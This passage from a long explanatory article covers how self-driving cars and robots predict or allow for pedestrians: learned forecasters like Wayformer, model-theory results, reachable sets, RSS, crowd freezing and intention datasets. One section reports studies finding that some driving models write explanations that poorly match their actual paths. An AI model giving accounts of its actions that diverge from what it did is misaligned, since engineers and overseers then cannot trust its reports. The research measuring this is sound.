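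A second stage turns this description into several possible futures. Each future has a probability and a path, with an expected position at each moment and a spread around it in two directions. On Waymo's public dataset, the network receives one second of history and predicts the next eight seconds at five positions per second, or 40 positions per future. For its benchmark results, Wayformer produced 64 futures and merged them into at most six.

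Each training example contains only one real future, which the researchers call *G*. The software finds the predicted future closest to *G*, labels it *î*, and adjusts the network to increase

log P(*î*) + log P(*G* | path *î*)

Suppose the network gives the woman a 70% chance of staying put, a 10% chance of stepping out and back, and a 20% chance of crossing, and in the recording she crosses. The first term is then log 0.2, or about −1.6, and training raises it by making crossing more probable. The second term moves the predicted crossing path towards the one she took. It does not directly change the other two paths, so over many examples each path can come to represent a different kind of movement. This largely answers the complaint that predictors average a person's possible positions and place them where nobody will be.

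The futures partly serve the same purpose as goals in inverse planning, but nobody decides what each one represents. Two of the six may both show the woman crossing, at different speeds. Nayakanti and colleagues acknowledge that a road user may have any of many "underlying intents unknown to an observer", and give this as a reason to predict several futures. *Beyond Self-Play* restores some of the missing structure by adding a separate module that issues high-level strategic commands, which the Wayformer-based part turns into motion.

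Nayakanti and colleagues found that the simplest design for Wayformer, their motion forecasting model, matched or beat more elaborate designs on two public benchmarks. It feeds all the inputs into one network without treating each kind differently. They conclude that motion forecasting "conforms to Occam's Razor". Their result supports removing human assumptions about how to combine maps with movements. It is weaker evidence that assumptions about goals are unnecessary, because they did not compare Wayformer with a model that infers goals.

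One common score ignores the probabilities a network assigns to its predicted paths, which matters for safety. The researchers compared versions of Wayformer by the average distance between the recorded path and the closest predicted path. If the woman crosses, a network that gave crossing a probability of 1% can score as well as one that gave it 60%, provided the path was accurate. A planner that relied on the 1% estimate might not slow down. However, the first term of the training formula penalises such a low probability, and the main rankings on the two public benchmarks also take the probabilities into account.

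### From forecasts to driving

A predictor like Wayformer can pick up only some of the signs of a person's goal in their posture and movement. The dataset describes each road user by position, size, velocity, acceleration, heading and turn signals, so a woman watching the traffic and a woman reading her phone can look identical in the data. The camera images show the difference, which is one reason to train a single system that takes in the images and drives the car.

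Waymo's research model EMMA went furthest in this direction. Waymo adapted it from Google's Gemini, a general-purpose model of images and text. In *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, Vanhoucke shows that EMMA takes in camera images, a command such as "turn left" and the car's own recent motion, and outputs the points the car should drive through next. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, the EMMA researchers reported poor spatial reasoning and high computing costs, so the model was a prototype that Waymo could not put in its cars.

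The system in Waymo's fleet keeps more structure. Its sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions and outputs objects with their properties. A slower part, derived from a vision-language model, handles scenes that need more interpretation. Waymo's slides on the design show both feeding a "world decoder" that outputs driving actions and, separately, predictions of other road users. Waymo gives engineering reasons for keeping recognisable objects in a system it trains end to end. The onboard checking layer can test a plan against them, simulators can use them to run efficiently at large scale, and they provide feedback that engineers can verify during training.

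Tesla is the best-known backer of driving with a single network. In 2024 it released driver-assistance software in which one network, trained on video, replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving. The British company Wayve also trains one network to turn sensor data into a driving plan, and its research model LINGO-2 could comment on its driving in words. These facts don't show how much checking software surrounds the network in either company's cars. Understanding AI argues that Tesla and Waymo differ less than people think, because Waymo now also trains its fleet's model end to end.

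Nvidia's Alpamayo models combine two networks. A vision-language model processes the scene and generates one sentence about what the car should do and why. A second network, which draws on the first, generates the car's path. Neither network is dedicated to predicting pedestrians' movements. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) credits some people with leading human annotation and others with building tools for labelling causes, so the sentences come partly from human judgment. The team also tested the model on a vehicle.

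Waymo keeps both a separate prediction output and a separate safety layer, and its managers present the safety layer as essential. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, says that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks, because even the best AI models hallucinate and a car has no refresh button. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, having spent more than 15 years on its own approach. But its practice shows that a company can believe in learned driving and still think it needs other safeguards.

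### Whether the networks model intentions anyway

Supporters of goal inference sometimes reply that a network which forecasts people well must have learned to represent their intentions. If so, the two camps would disagree only about whether engineers should build in an explicit variable for intentions. Probing studies test this most directly, and so far their findings support only a weaker claim.

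Taş and Wagner used linear probes on three motion-forecasting networks, including a version of Wayformer, and recovered speed, acceleration, direction of travel and type of road user with high accuracy. To steer the forecasts, they compared the networks' internal activity for opposite cases, such as fast and slow road users, and calculated the main direction in which it differed. With some refinement, steering along the speed direction at a setting of −50 cut the predicted speed by roughly 50%.

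When Taş and Wagner roughly halved everyone's future speed in test recordings, one network's closest forecast was off by 3.3 metres on average. Steering the network towards lower speeds reduced the error to 1.2 metres without any retraining. Networks of this kind therefore hold information about movement that engineers can find and adjust.

Speed and direction are physical facts, though, and none of the four features is an intention. In the study, the direction in the network's activity that led from "pedestrian" to "vehicle" was only about 11 degrees from the one that led from "slow" to "fast", so a researcher who found a direction for "wants to cross" might be looking at little more than walking speed. Jeon and colleagues' probes, which recovered where nearby vehicles would be a few seconds later, may also have picked up motion rather than intention.

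A convincing test would need pairs of pedestrians who move alike in similar surroundings but have different goals. If a probe could tell them apart, and if changing the network's activity along the direction the probe found changed the forecast in the right way, the network would have an implicit model of goals in a fairly strong sense. Even then, Richens and colleagues warn that a trained probe can leave it unclear whether the knowledge is in the network, the probe or both. What any probe could find is also limited, because a network's activity cannot contain more information about a particular pedestrian's goal than its inputs do. A moving box on a map provides less of that information than a video of the pedestrian's face.

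### Two theorems about models

Neither of the two theorems that writers usually cite on this question shows that a safe system must model human intentions. Some people think mathematics proves that any system that controls its surroundings well must contain a model of those surroundings. They infer that a safe car must model people, since people are part of its surroundings.

Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970) considers a regulator that responds to events in a system. The event and the response together determine an outcome, and the frequencies of the events are fixed. A regulator is successful if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, which measures how varied they are. Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest successful regulator always gives the same response to the same event.

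The proof starts with a regulator that sometimes gives different responses to the same event, where those responses lead to different outcomes. Shifting some probability from one response to the other would make the outcomes more uneven and reduce their entropy, so this regulator is not the best possible. All the responses that a best possible regulator uses for a given event must therefore lead to the same outcome, so it can use just one of them. Its responses are then a function of the events, and Conant and Ashby call that function a model.

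Most people mean much more by "model" than Conant and Ashby do. A car that drives at 20 km/h past every bus stop, whatever the people there are doing, has a fixed response to each event, so it would count as a model under their definition. Richens and colleagues object that the supposed model can be a constant function like this one, and Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that the definition covers systems that use no internal model. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* calls the title and summary of Conant and Ashby's paper possibly the most misleading its author has seen in mathematics. Low entropy is also a strange standard for safety, since a car that hit every pedestrian would produce perfectly uniform outcomes. Conant and Ashby concede that a needlessly complicated regulator can be just as successful without being a model.

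Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, support part of the idea. They prove that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment that it updates from what it senses. An engineer could describe the 20 km/h car this way, but the car would still have no variable for what the woman wants.

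Richens and colleagues prove something stronger, from stronger premises. Their world has a finite number of states, the agent can see which state it is in, every state is reachable from every other, and the probabilities never change. The agent can pursue many different goals, including sequences of up to *n* steps. For each goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance that any agent could have. Given all this, someone who only watches which actions the agent chooses for which goals can work out how the world responds to its actions. If *P* is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

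√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

The observer offers the agent a choice between two bets. For example, an agent that will try an action a hundred times can aim for either at most ten successes or more than ten, and its first move shows which it has chosen. A competent agent picks the more likely bet, so the observer can vary the threshold until the agent switches and work out *P* from the switching point.

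The formula allows errors about rare events that are large relative to their probabilities. With *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error is about 4.5 percentage points for an event with a true probability of 10%. For an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000, it is about 0.47 percentage points, nearly five times the probability itself. Richens and colleagues state that agents need not learn some low-probability transitions. In the earlier example of a car passing a pedestrian, the right decision changed at a 1 in 1,000 chance that the person would cross.

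Driving systems also fall outside the premises. A robotaxi pursues a narrow range of goals that excludes, for example, approaching a hundred waiting pedestrians and having at most ten step out. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only the immediate result of its next action need not have learned a world model. They assume that the agent observes the whole state of the world, whereas intentions are hidden. They leave open what an agent that observes only part of the state would have to learn about hidden variables.

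Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that see only part of the world and act partly at random, with δ below one half. But the goals in the proof still refer to the hidden states. Cifuentes notes that if goals refer only to what the agent can observe, even an optimal agent need not know the underlying world. The goal "do not hit anyone" concerns physical contact, so a car could meet it by predicting where people will go, and neither theorem requires the car to represent why they go there.

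### Driving models that write out their reasons

Alpamayo is one of a growing number of driving models that produce a written explanation along with a path. The explanation might be that a pedestrian is about to cross and the car will slow down. This plain-English description of the pedestrian's intention counts as an explicit intention model only if it helps determine what the car does.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this in four models by editing the reasoning text and leaving the images unchanged. For example, they might change a sentence about stopping for a pedestrian in the crosswalk to say that the path was clear and the car should keep its speed. The model then generated a driving path from the edited text. Because any change of wording can shift the path a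 little, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase that kept the meaning. To give a sense of scale, they compared the result with the effect of blanking out the cameras.

In two of the models, AutoVLA and ORION, changing the meaning of the text moved the path about 3% as much as blanking the cameras did. Deleting the text or replacing it with filler had a larger effect, about 16%. These models seem to need some text in the slot, but its meaning seems to have little effect on the path. Changing the meaning had a larger effect, 14% to 19%, in Alpamayo-1.5, the newer of the two Alpamayo models.

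Manalu and colleagues call the link between the model's stated decision and its path weak, but comparing it with the effect of removing the camera images may make it look weaker than it is. In Alpamayo-1.5, reversing the stated decision moved the end of the path by about 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did, which is enough to matter to a person standing at the kerb. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) found a much weaker effect in the same model. Inserted explanations that called for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration in the same scene produced nearly identical paths whenever the model had either camera images or the car's recent motion. The two studies may disagree because they changed the text in different ways. Neither found that the text was the main influence on the path.

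The unedited explanations were not always accurate either. Manalu and colleagues collected cases in which a model said it would move left or right, and checked whether its path ended on that side.

| Model | Driving scenes from | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) |
| AutoVLA | PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) |
| Alpamayo-R1 | PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) |
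| Alpamayo-1.5 | PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) |

The Alpamayo models did about as well as chance. The end of the path is a crude measure, since a car that nudges left around a parked van may be back in the middle of its lane a few seconds later. AutoVLA's words usually matched its path, but editing their meaning hardly changed the path, so the agreement probably arose because both came from the same view of the scene.

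The written reasoning does respond to what the cameras show. When the researchers erased the object that a model had named as its reason, the new explanation no longer mentioned it, although the new path did not always match that explanation. In training experiments from an earlier study, *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), removing the written reasoning barely changed planning scores, while removing information about the car's own motion and route lowered them a great deal.

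When a car's explanations are poorly connected to its driving, its behavior is harder to verify. After a near miss, an engineer who reads "yielding to the pedestrian" in the log cannot assume that the car slowed down because of the pedestrian, or that it would do so again. The car may still be safe, since its path may be excellent for reasons that the text fails to capture, and supporters of learned predictors never claimed that safety depends on the text.

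### What Waymo's safety record can settle

The most impressive evidence for learned driving is Waymo's crash record. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that its cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. That works out to about 185 crashes for Waymo's cars, compared with about 1,030 for human drivers. Waymo (2026) bases its analysis on more than 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports that the gap is even wider for crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists.

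An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. Over roughly 50 million miles, they had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The reduction varied widely by city, from 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles to 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). The size of the advantage evidently depends on the streets and the human drivers used for comparison, as well as on the software.

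These figures are strong evidence that the whole service is safer than human drivers where it operates, but they don't show which component makes it safer. Waymo's cars have lidar and radar as well as cameras, they are never drunk or tired, and a separate layer checks every plan. Any of these could prevent crashes even if the forecasts of pedestrians were mediocre. The figures also don't show that a car can do without an intention model. Waymo's slides list "agent predictions" among the outputs of its driving model. That term could cover only the paths people will take, or also an estimate of whether someone means to cross.

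To measure how much one component contributes, Waymo would have to run the same cars on the same streets with that component changed, which would be hard to justify on public roads. It could run the comparison in simulation instead. Waymo (2026) has built a generative model that produces realistic camera and lidar data for events its cars have rarely or never encountered. But the result would then depend on how the simulated pedestrians behave when a car does something new, and a person or a network would have to determine that behavior.

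## The view that limits on motion are enough

On 28 August 2026, Ben Fisher was crossing Sanchez Street in San Francisco with his two-year-old daughter when she fell in the crosswalk. By his account, a Waymo robotaxi that had been waiting at a stop sign began to move into the intersection just as she stumbled. He rushed forward with her stroller to put himself between her and the car, which stopped about 13 feet (4 metres) away. The car signalled that it was yielding to pedestrians, but Fisher didn't wait to see whether it would stop. Maxwell (2026), in *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell*, quotes him as saying that his daughter "could have very easily been killed". Waymo says its sensors had detected the pedestrians and the car had stopped before he pushed the stroller in front of it.

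Whichever account is right, the girl did not intend to fall. A goal-inference model might have correctly inferred that she was heading for the far pavement, forecast that she would soon be out of the way, and been wrong about where she would be two seconds later. Other accidents also move people in ways unrelated to their goals. In 2023 a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, and no model could have predicted this from the pedestrian's goals.

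Supporters of motion limits conclude that engineers should concentrate on the machine's own movement. If a car can always stop before it reaches any place where a person might be, it doesn't matter whether the person is crossing, waiting for a bus or lying in the road. Engineers can check that the car meets this standard by measuring distances, speeds and braking performance, without having to decide what anyone was thinking. Meeting it may not make people feel safe, though. If Waymo's account is right, the car was no threat to the girl by the time her father stepped in, but he could not be sure of that.

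### Every place a person could be

The basic tool is the *reachable set*, which contains every position a person could occupy at a given future moment, based on where they are now and some limit on how they can move. If the woman at the bus stop can move at up to 1.5 metres per second, her reachable set after two seconds is a disc of radius 3 metres. The car has to allow for the whole disc, however unlikely she is to reach some parts of it.

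People who are already moving can't change direction instantly, so a limit on acceleration rules out some positions. If a person at position *p* has velocity *v* and can accelerate by at most *a* in any direction, their position after *t* seconds must lie within a disc centred on *p* + *vt* with radius ½*at*². Suppose the woman is walking at 1.5 m/s and *a* is 2 m/s². Half a second from now, she must be within 25 centimetres of a point 75 centimetres ahead of her. Two seconds from now, she must be within 4 metres of a point 3 metres ahead, so she could have turned round. The software can keep only the positions that satisfy both limits.

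The engineer Matthias Althoff and colleagues use reachable sets to check a car's plans. The car starts a manoeuvre only if the software has found an emergency ending, usually braking to a standstill, that keeps the car out of everyone's reachable set until it has stopped. A moment later the software looks for a new manoeuvre that also has a safe ending, and if it finds none, the car carries out the ending it already has. The car always has a safe way to stop, as long as people stay within the limits and the sensors have found everyone.

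Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which takes its name from a type of equation, starts from the collision and works backwards. It treats the encounter as a game in which the robot makes the best possible moves and the person makes the worst, whatever the person really wants. For each starting situation *x*, the software computes

*V*(*x*) = max min (smallest distance between them − distance that counts as a collision)

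The robot's moves maximise this quantity and the person's moves minimise it. If *V* is positive, the robot can avoid a collision whatever the person does. It can therefore pursue its task freely until *V* is about to reach zero. It must then take the best evasive action, which may be a swerve. This method can require a lot of computation because the software usually stores *V* on a grid. With 100 values for each variable, four variables need 100 million grid points and six need a trillion.

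Reachable sets can also be too large to be useful. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) gives the example of a pedestrian on a zebra crossing with two automated cars approaching. Conventional methods overestimate where the pedestrian could go by so much that neither car can proceed. The researchers instead build smaller sets based on recordings of earlier pedestrians and what the current pedestrian is doing. *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020), a survey, lists another approach, by Koschi, Pek, Beikirch and Althoff, which takes formalised traffic rules into account. Both approaches let cars move sooner, but the safety guarantee then depends on the pedestrian resembling earlier ones or obeying the rules.

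### Robots that stop before the worker arrives

Motion limits already protect people in factories. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, absorbed earlier guidance on robots that share space with workers. One method it allows is *speed and separation monitoring*, in which the robot keeps far enough from any worker to stop before contact. The minimum distance is

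*S* = *S*ₕ + *S*ᵣ + *S*ₛ + *C* + *Z*

Here *S*ₕ is how far the worker can travel before the robot stops, *S*ᵣ is how far the robot travels before it starts to brake, and *S*ₛ is its braking distance. *C* allows for a hand or arm that gets past the sensors before they detect it, and *Z* covers errors in measuring where the worker and the robot are. If the system does not measure the worker's speed, the calculation must use a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second towards the robot.

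Suppose that an arm moving towards a worker at 1 m/s takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake, and that *C* and *Z* add up to 0.2 metres. The worker can cover 0.64 metres in those 0.4 seconds. The arm covers 0.1 metres before braking and 0.15 metres while braking, so the minimum distance is about 1.1 metres. At half the speed, the arm brakes in half the time and the minimum distance falls to about 0.7 metres. The robot can therefore keep working as someone approaches, as long as it slows down.

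This works well for a robot arm because it can stop in a fraction of a second and is harmless once it has stopped. Production slows when workers often come close, and experiments can test whether a robot that anticipates their movements recovers some of the lost time. A car, however, can create a hazard by stopping. Maxwell describes an empty Waymo in Denver that stopped suddenly in the middle of the street and set off a chain-reaction crash among three human-driven vehicles. The police found that the Waymo was not at fault and cited one of the drivers for following too closely.

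### How slowly a car would have to pass

On the road, the cost of a strict limit depends mostly on how close people stand to the traffic. Suppose a woman is standing at a distance *d* from the strip of road that the car will drive over, and may step out at any moment at 1.5 metres per second. She reaches the strip after *d*/1.5 seconds. The car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², a little more gently than in the earlier stopping-distance example. From a speed of *v* metres per second, it stops in

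0.5*v* + *v*²/12 metres

If she steps out when the car is further away than this, it brakes and stops short of her. If the car is closer, it cannot stop in time, so it must keep going and get its front end past her before she reaches its path. The hardest case is when the car is only just too close to stop. At a steady speed, it takes 0.5 + *v*/12 seconds to cover the remaining distance, and she must take at least that long to reach its path:

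0.5 + *v*/12 ≤ *d*/1.5

*v* ≤ 12(*d*/1.5 − 0.5)

If she stands 1 metre from the car's path, the highest safe speed is 2 metres per second, or about 7 km/h. At 2 metres, the limit is 10 metres per second, or 36 km/h. The table also shows results for someone who runs out at 3 metres per second.

| Distance from the car's path | Highest speed if the person walks out | Highest speed if the person runs out |
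|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 7 km/h | The car cannot pass |
| 1.5 m | 22 km/h | The car cannot pass |
| 2 m | 36 km/h | 7 km/h |
| 2.5 m | 50 km/h | 14 km/h |

Each extra half-metre of clearance lets a car pass about 14 km/h faster without hitting someone who walks out, so moving over can help more than slowing down. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a group of people on the pavement 25 metres ahead. On the assumptions used here, the car needs 26 metres to stop. One of its options is to hold its speed and move 1 metre sideways to miss a pedestrian who stepped out. At that speed it needs about 2.6 metres of clearance, so the extra metre is enough only if its original path was at least 1.6 metres from the people.

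These speeds only prevent the front of the car from hitting the woman, so she could still walk into its side. If the car must be stationary by the time she reaches its path, wherever it is, the limits halve to 3.6 km/h at 1 metre and 18 km/h at 2 metres. However, the limits are stricter than necessary in one respect, because they assume that she reaches full walking speed instantly, which nobody does.

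Slowing to 7 km/h for the 20 metres around one bus stop adds roughly ten seconds to a journey. On a 500-metre shopping street where people stand a metre from the traffic along its whole length, the car would take more than four minutes at that speed, compared with 50 seconds at 36 km/h. Human drivers routinely pass people at that distance much faster than 7 km/h, trusting them to stay where they are.

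### Freezing in a crowd

A robot that moves among pedestrians may find no safe speed. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the "freezing robot" problem, in which the surroundings become so complex that the planning software rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres.

Reachable sets make freezing very likely. In a crowd with one person per square metre, if each person's set is a disc whose radius grows at 1.5 metres per second, the discs' total area equals the floor's in less than 0.4 seconds. More accurate forecasts would shrink the sets, so uncertainty seems to be the cause of the freezing.

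Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that this diagnosis is wrong. Suppose the robot knows exactly where everyone will walk, but treats their paths as fixed whatever it does. If a row of people walks towards it shoulder to shoulder, it has no gap to aim for. As more people enter a fixed area, their paths fill the remaining space, and even the robot's best route gets worse. People get through crowds by making room for one another, and a robot that ignores this would freeze even with perfect forecasts.

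Trautman therefore treats the robot as a member of the crowd and assigns a probability to each combination of everyone's paths:

P(all paths) ∝ ψ × P(robot's path) × P(path 1) × … × P(path *n*)

The factor ψ makes the people and the robot avoid one another in the model. For every pair at every moment, the software computes 1 − α exp(−*d*²/2*h*²), where *d* is the distance between the two, and multiplies the results. When two are far apart, their term is close to 1 and has little effect. When they nearly touch, it falls towards 1 − α, which makes that combination of paths improbable. The number *h* sets how close they must be for this to matter. In the most probable combinations, everyone gives way a little, and the robot follows its own path in one of them. If someone doesn't give way, the new observations outweigh the expectation of cooperation, and the robot goes around that person.

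Trautman tested the idea in 488 runs in a busy dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, a cooperative planner that also modelled several possible goals for each person did about as well as a human steering the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely about twice as often as a cooperative planner that didn't model multiple goals, and more than three times as often as the one that did. Most of the improvement therefore came from modelling cooperation, although modelling goals seems to have helped too.

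A planner that rules out every normal path may choose a strange one instead of freezing. In one of Trautman's examples, the robot hit a wall while trying to make way for people. A supporter of motion limits could answer that a frozen robot is at least safe, but that doesn't apply when the robot keeps moving.

Other researchers have looked for ways to keep robots moving. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) forecasts pedestrians' paths, identifies the zone where the robot could freeze or get in people's way, and steers the robot around it. This reduced freezing by more than 80% in challenging scenarios. The robot in *L2B* (2020) can address the people around it to clear a path. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) agrees with Trautman that a robot needs a model of how people and robots jointly avoid one another.

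However, people do not always cooperate. In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) had 80 people work in pairs to build towers of blocks while a robot crossed the same cramped space. People often did not make way for the robot when it made way for them. Prediction models that assumed cooperation did no better than simpler ones, and moving the robot more efficiently often made people less comfortable and less efficient. It is also unclear how well the remedies work in denser crowds than their designers tried. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) notes that many demonstrations do not report tests in denser crowds.

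### Allowing only for reasonable behaviour

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, accept that driving is impossible if a car must allow for the extreme worst case. Their proposal, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), requires a car to allow for the worst reasonable behaviour by other road users. A car that follows RSS should never cause a collision, though it may be involved in one.

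"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" proposes a rule that engineers could prove, because proof by driving takes too long. Its target is one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate it gives for human drivers. The paper estimates that showing this on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and that the count would have to start again after any change to the planning software. That distance is more than a hundred times the one in Waymo's latest safety analysis.

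The best-known part of RSS is a safe following distance:

*d* = *v*₁ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*₁ + *a*ρ)²/2*b* − *v*₂²/2*B*

The rear car is travelling at *v*₁ and the front car at *v*₂. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to *a* in that time, and then brakes at *b* or more. The front car may brake at up to *B*. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before braking, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

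If both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, ρ is 0.5 seconds, and *a*, *b* and *B* are 2, 6 and 8 m/s², the safe distance is about 14 metres. If the rear car had to allow for the front car stopping instantly, the last term would be zero and the distance would be about 26 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that treating every car ahead as stationary would not allow a normal flow of traffic.

A proof by induction shows that a car obeying this rule never hits the one in front. The rear car starts at a safe distance. Whenever the distance becomes unsafe, the car must brake, and the formula leaves just enough room to stop or regain a safe distance without a collision. The same reasoning then applies to the next unsafe moment. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked proof that the rule prevents collisions. The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than *B*.

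RSS extends the same approach to pedestrians, with different numbers. A woman standing on a residential street might set off in any direction. In the RSS example, she speeds up at 2 m/s² for half a second, then slows to a stop at the same rate. She covers 25 centimetres in each phase, so the car must be able to stay at least 50 centimetres from where she was standing. The passing-speed calculation above is much stricter, and does not let a car pass within 75 centimetres at any speed, because it assumes that she keeps walking. Stopping after one second may be realistic if she has seen the car, but not if she is reading her phone, so the 50-centimetre figure depends on an assumption about her attention.

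The rules are less strict for cars that have priority. If a pedestrian is waiting at a red light and the car has a green one, the car may drive at normal speed on the assumption that she will stay on the pavement. If she steps out while the car still has room to stop, it must brake. If she steps out too late for it to stop and it hits her, the car is not responsible under RSS.

A car may also assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car will not jump out. In Santa Monica in January 2026, a child got out of a vehicle in a queue and hurried across the road between it and the one in front. According to the NTSB, America's transport accident investigator, a Waymo going 17 mph (27 km/h) braked but hit her. Waymo told the news site Semafor, which reported minor injuries, that the car had slowed to under 6 mph before contact. At that speed it had less than an eighth of its original kinetic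 energy. On the earlier assumptions, to pass her safely at 27 km/h it would have needed 1.7 metres of clearance if she walked out and 3.4 metres if she ran. The crash shows what can happen when the RSS assumption is false, but it does not show that Waymo's software uses that assumption.

### Does a limit amount to a model of people?

Critics object that any motion limit loose enough to use relies on a model of people. Even supporters of such limits write down their assumptions about people. IEEE 2846, an engineering standard from 2022, lists the kinds of assumptions that a car's safety model should make about other road users, such as how fast they may move, how hard they may brake and how long they take to respond. It does not set the values. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set them, because they determine what drivers may expect of one another. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021)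 points out that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) distinguishes assertive from aggressive driving, and that this distinction depends on what a particular society accepts.

The objection is correct, but it does not show that a car must infer goals. The assumption that a pedestrian will not step out faster than 1.5 metres per second is a claim about people, but it applies whether she is going to the pharmacy, waiting for a bus or checking whether the bus is coming. It is also easier to test than a claim about her goals, which researchers cannot observe directly, because they can film thousands of pedestrians and count how many exceed the limit.

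Mistakes in the two kinds of model also have different effects. If engineers assume too high a top speed for pedestrians, the car wastes time. If they assume too low a speed, the car is unsafe around anyone who moves faster, but engineers know in advance which people those are. An inferred goal can be wrong about one person for reasons nobody foresaw, and the car may speed up towards her as a result.

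This defence is weaker for the other assumptions in RSS, which are predictions that a pedestrian will wait for the signal, stop when a car approaches or stay behind a parked van. They apply to everyone in the same situation, so they still don't require a variable for the pedestrian's intention. But they leave out evidence about the individual. For example, the car's cameras may show that a woman sprinting to catch her bus isn't slowing down for a red light at a crossing. The car could drop its assumption once she breaks the rule, but she would already be in the road.

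Engineers can also combine limits with predictions. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) does this for a drone that flies around a walking person. The potential gain is clearest when a car passes someone standing a metre from its path. The car can slow to 7 km/h, or it can go faster on the assumption that she will stay put. In the earlier pedestrian example, going faster was worthwhile only when the chance of her crossing was below 1 in 1,000. A model of her intentions would therefore have to be wrong very rarely when it predicts that someone will stay put.

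## What pedestrian-intention datasets measure, and how well models do

Engineers need to know how often a model is wrong before they let a car speed up past someone the model predicts will stay put. Researchers test such models on recorded street scenes, which show whether a pedestrian crossed but not whether she wanted to. In *PIE*, Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues note that finding out would require interviewing people on the street and watching what they did after the car had passed. They considered this infeasible, so they asked observers to judge whether the pedestrians wanted to cross.

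### Three collections of street video

JAAD (Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving), the oldest of the three main datasets, contains 346 short dashcam clips from North America and Europe. It has boxes around about 2,800 pedestrians and behaviour labels for 686 of them. Its intention labels are crude. Annotators gave "no intention to cross" to bystanders who did not interact with the car or who seemed irrelevant, and "intention to cross" to everyone else. Rasouli and Kotseruba, who helped create JAAD, left these labels out of their 2024 experiments because of obvious biases. Researchers still use JAAD to test predictions of pedestrians' actions, although it gives the car's speed only in categories such as "moving slow" and "decelerating".

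The same group released PIE (Pedestrian Intention Estimation) in 2019. It contains more than six hours of daytime driving footage from downtown Toronto, along with the car's exact speed, and covers 1,842 pedestrians near the road. To label their intentions, Rasouli and colleagues cut a clip of about three seconds for each pedestrian, usually ending 1.5 to 3 seconds before the person crossed or lost the chance to cross in front of the car. Viewers saw the person marked with a red arrow and answered "Does this pedestrian want to cross the street?" on a five-point scale from a definite no to a definite yes. Five people in a laboratory watched every clip, and online workers in Canada and the United States supplied ten more answers for each. The 27,630 responses came from more than 700 people, and each clip's label is the average of its responses.

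*PSI* (Pedestrian Situated Intent; Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses harder scenes. Its clips come from a study in which 110 drivers kept cameras running in their own cars for a year, over 1.4 million miles. Among more than 70,000 encounters with pedestrians, annotators found over 3,000 in which, at some moment, the car and the pedestrian would have collided if neither had then changed speed or direction. PSI contains 196 of these, chosen at random, each 15 seconds long. Between 9 and 24 people, from a pool of 74 licensed drivers, labelled each clip frame by frame. They marked whether the pedestrian intended to cross in front of the car before it arrived, with "not sure" as an option, and wrote down their reasons.

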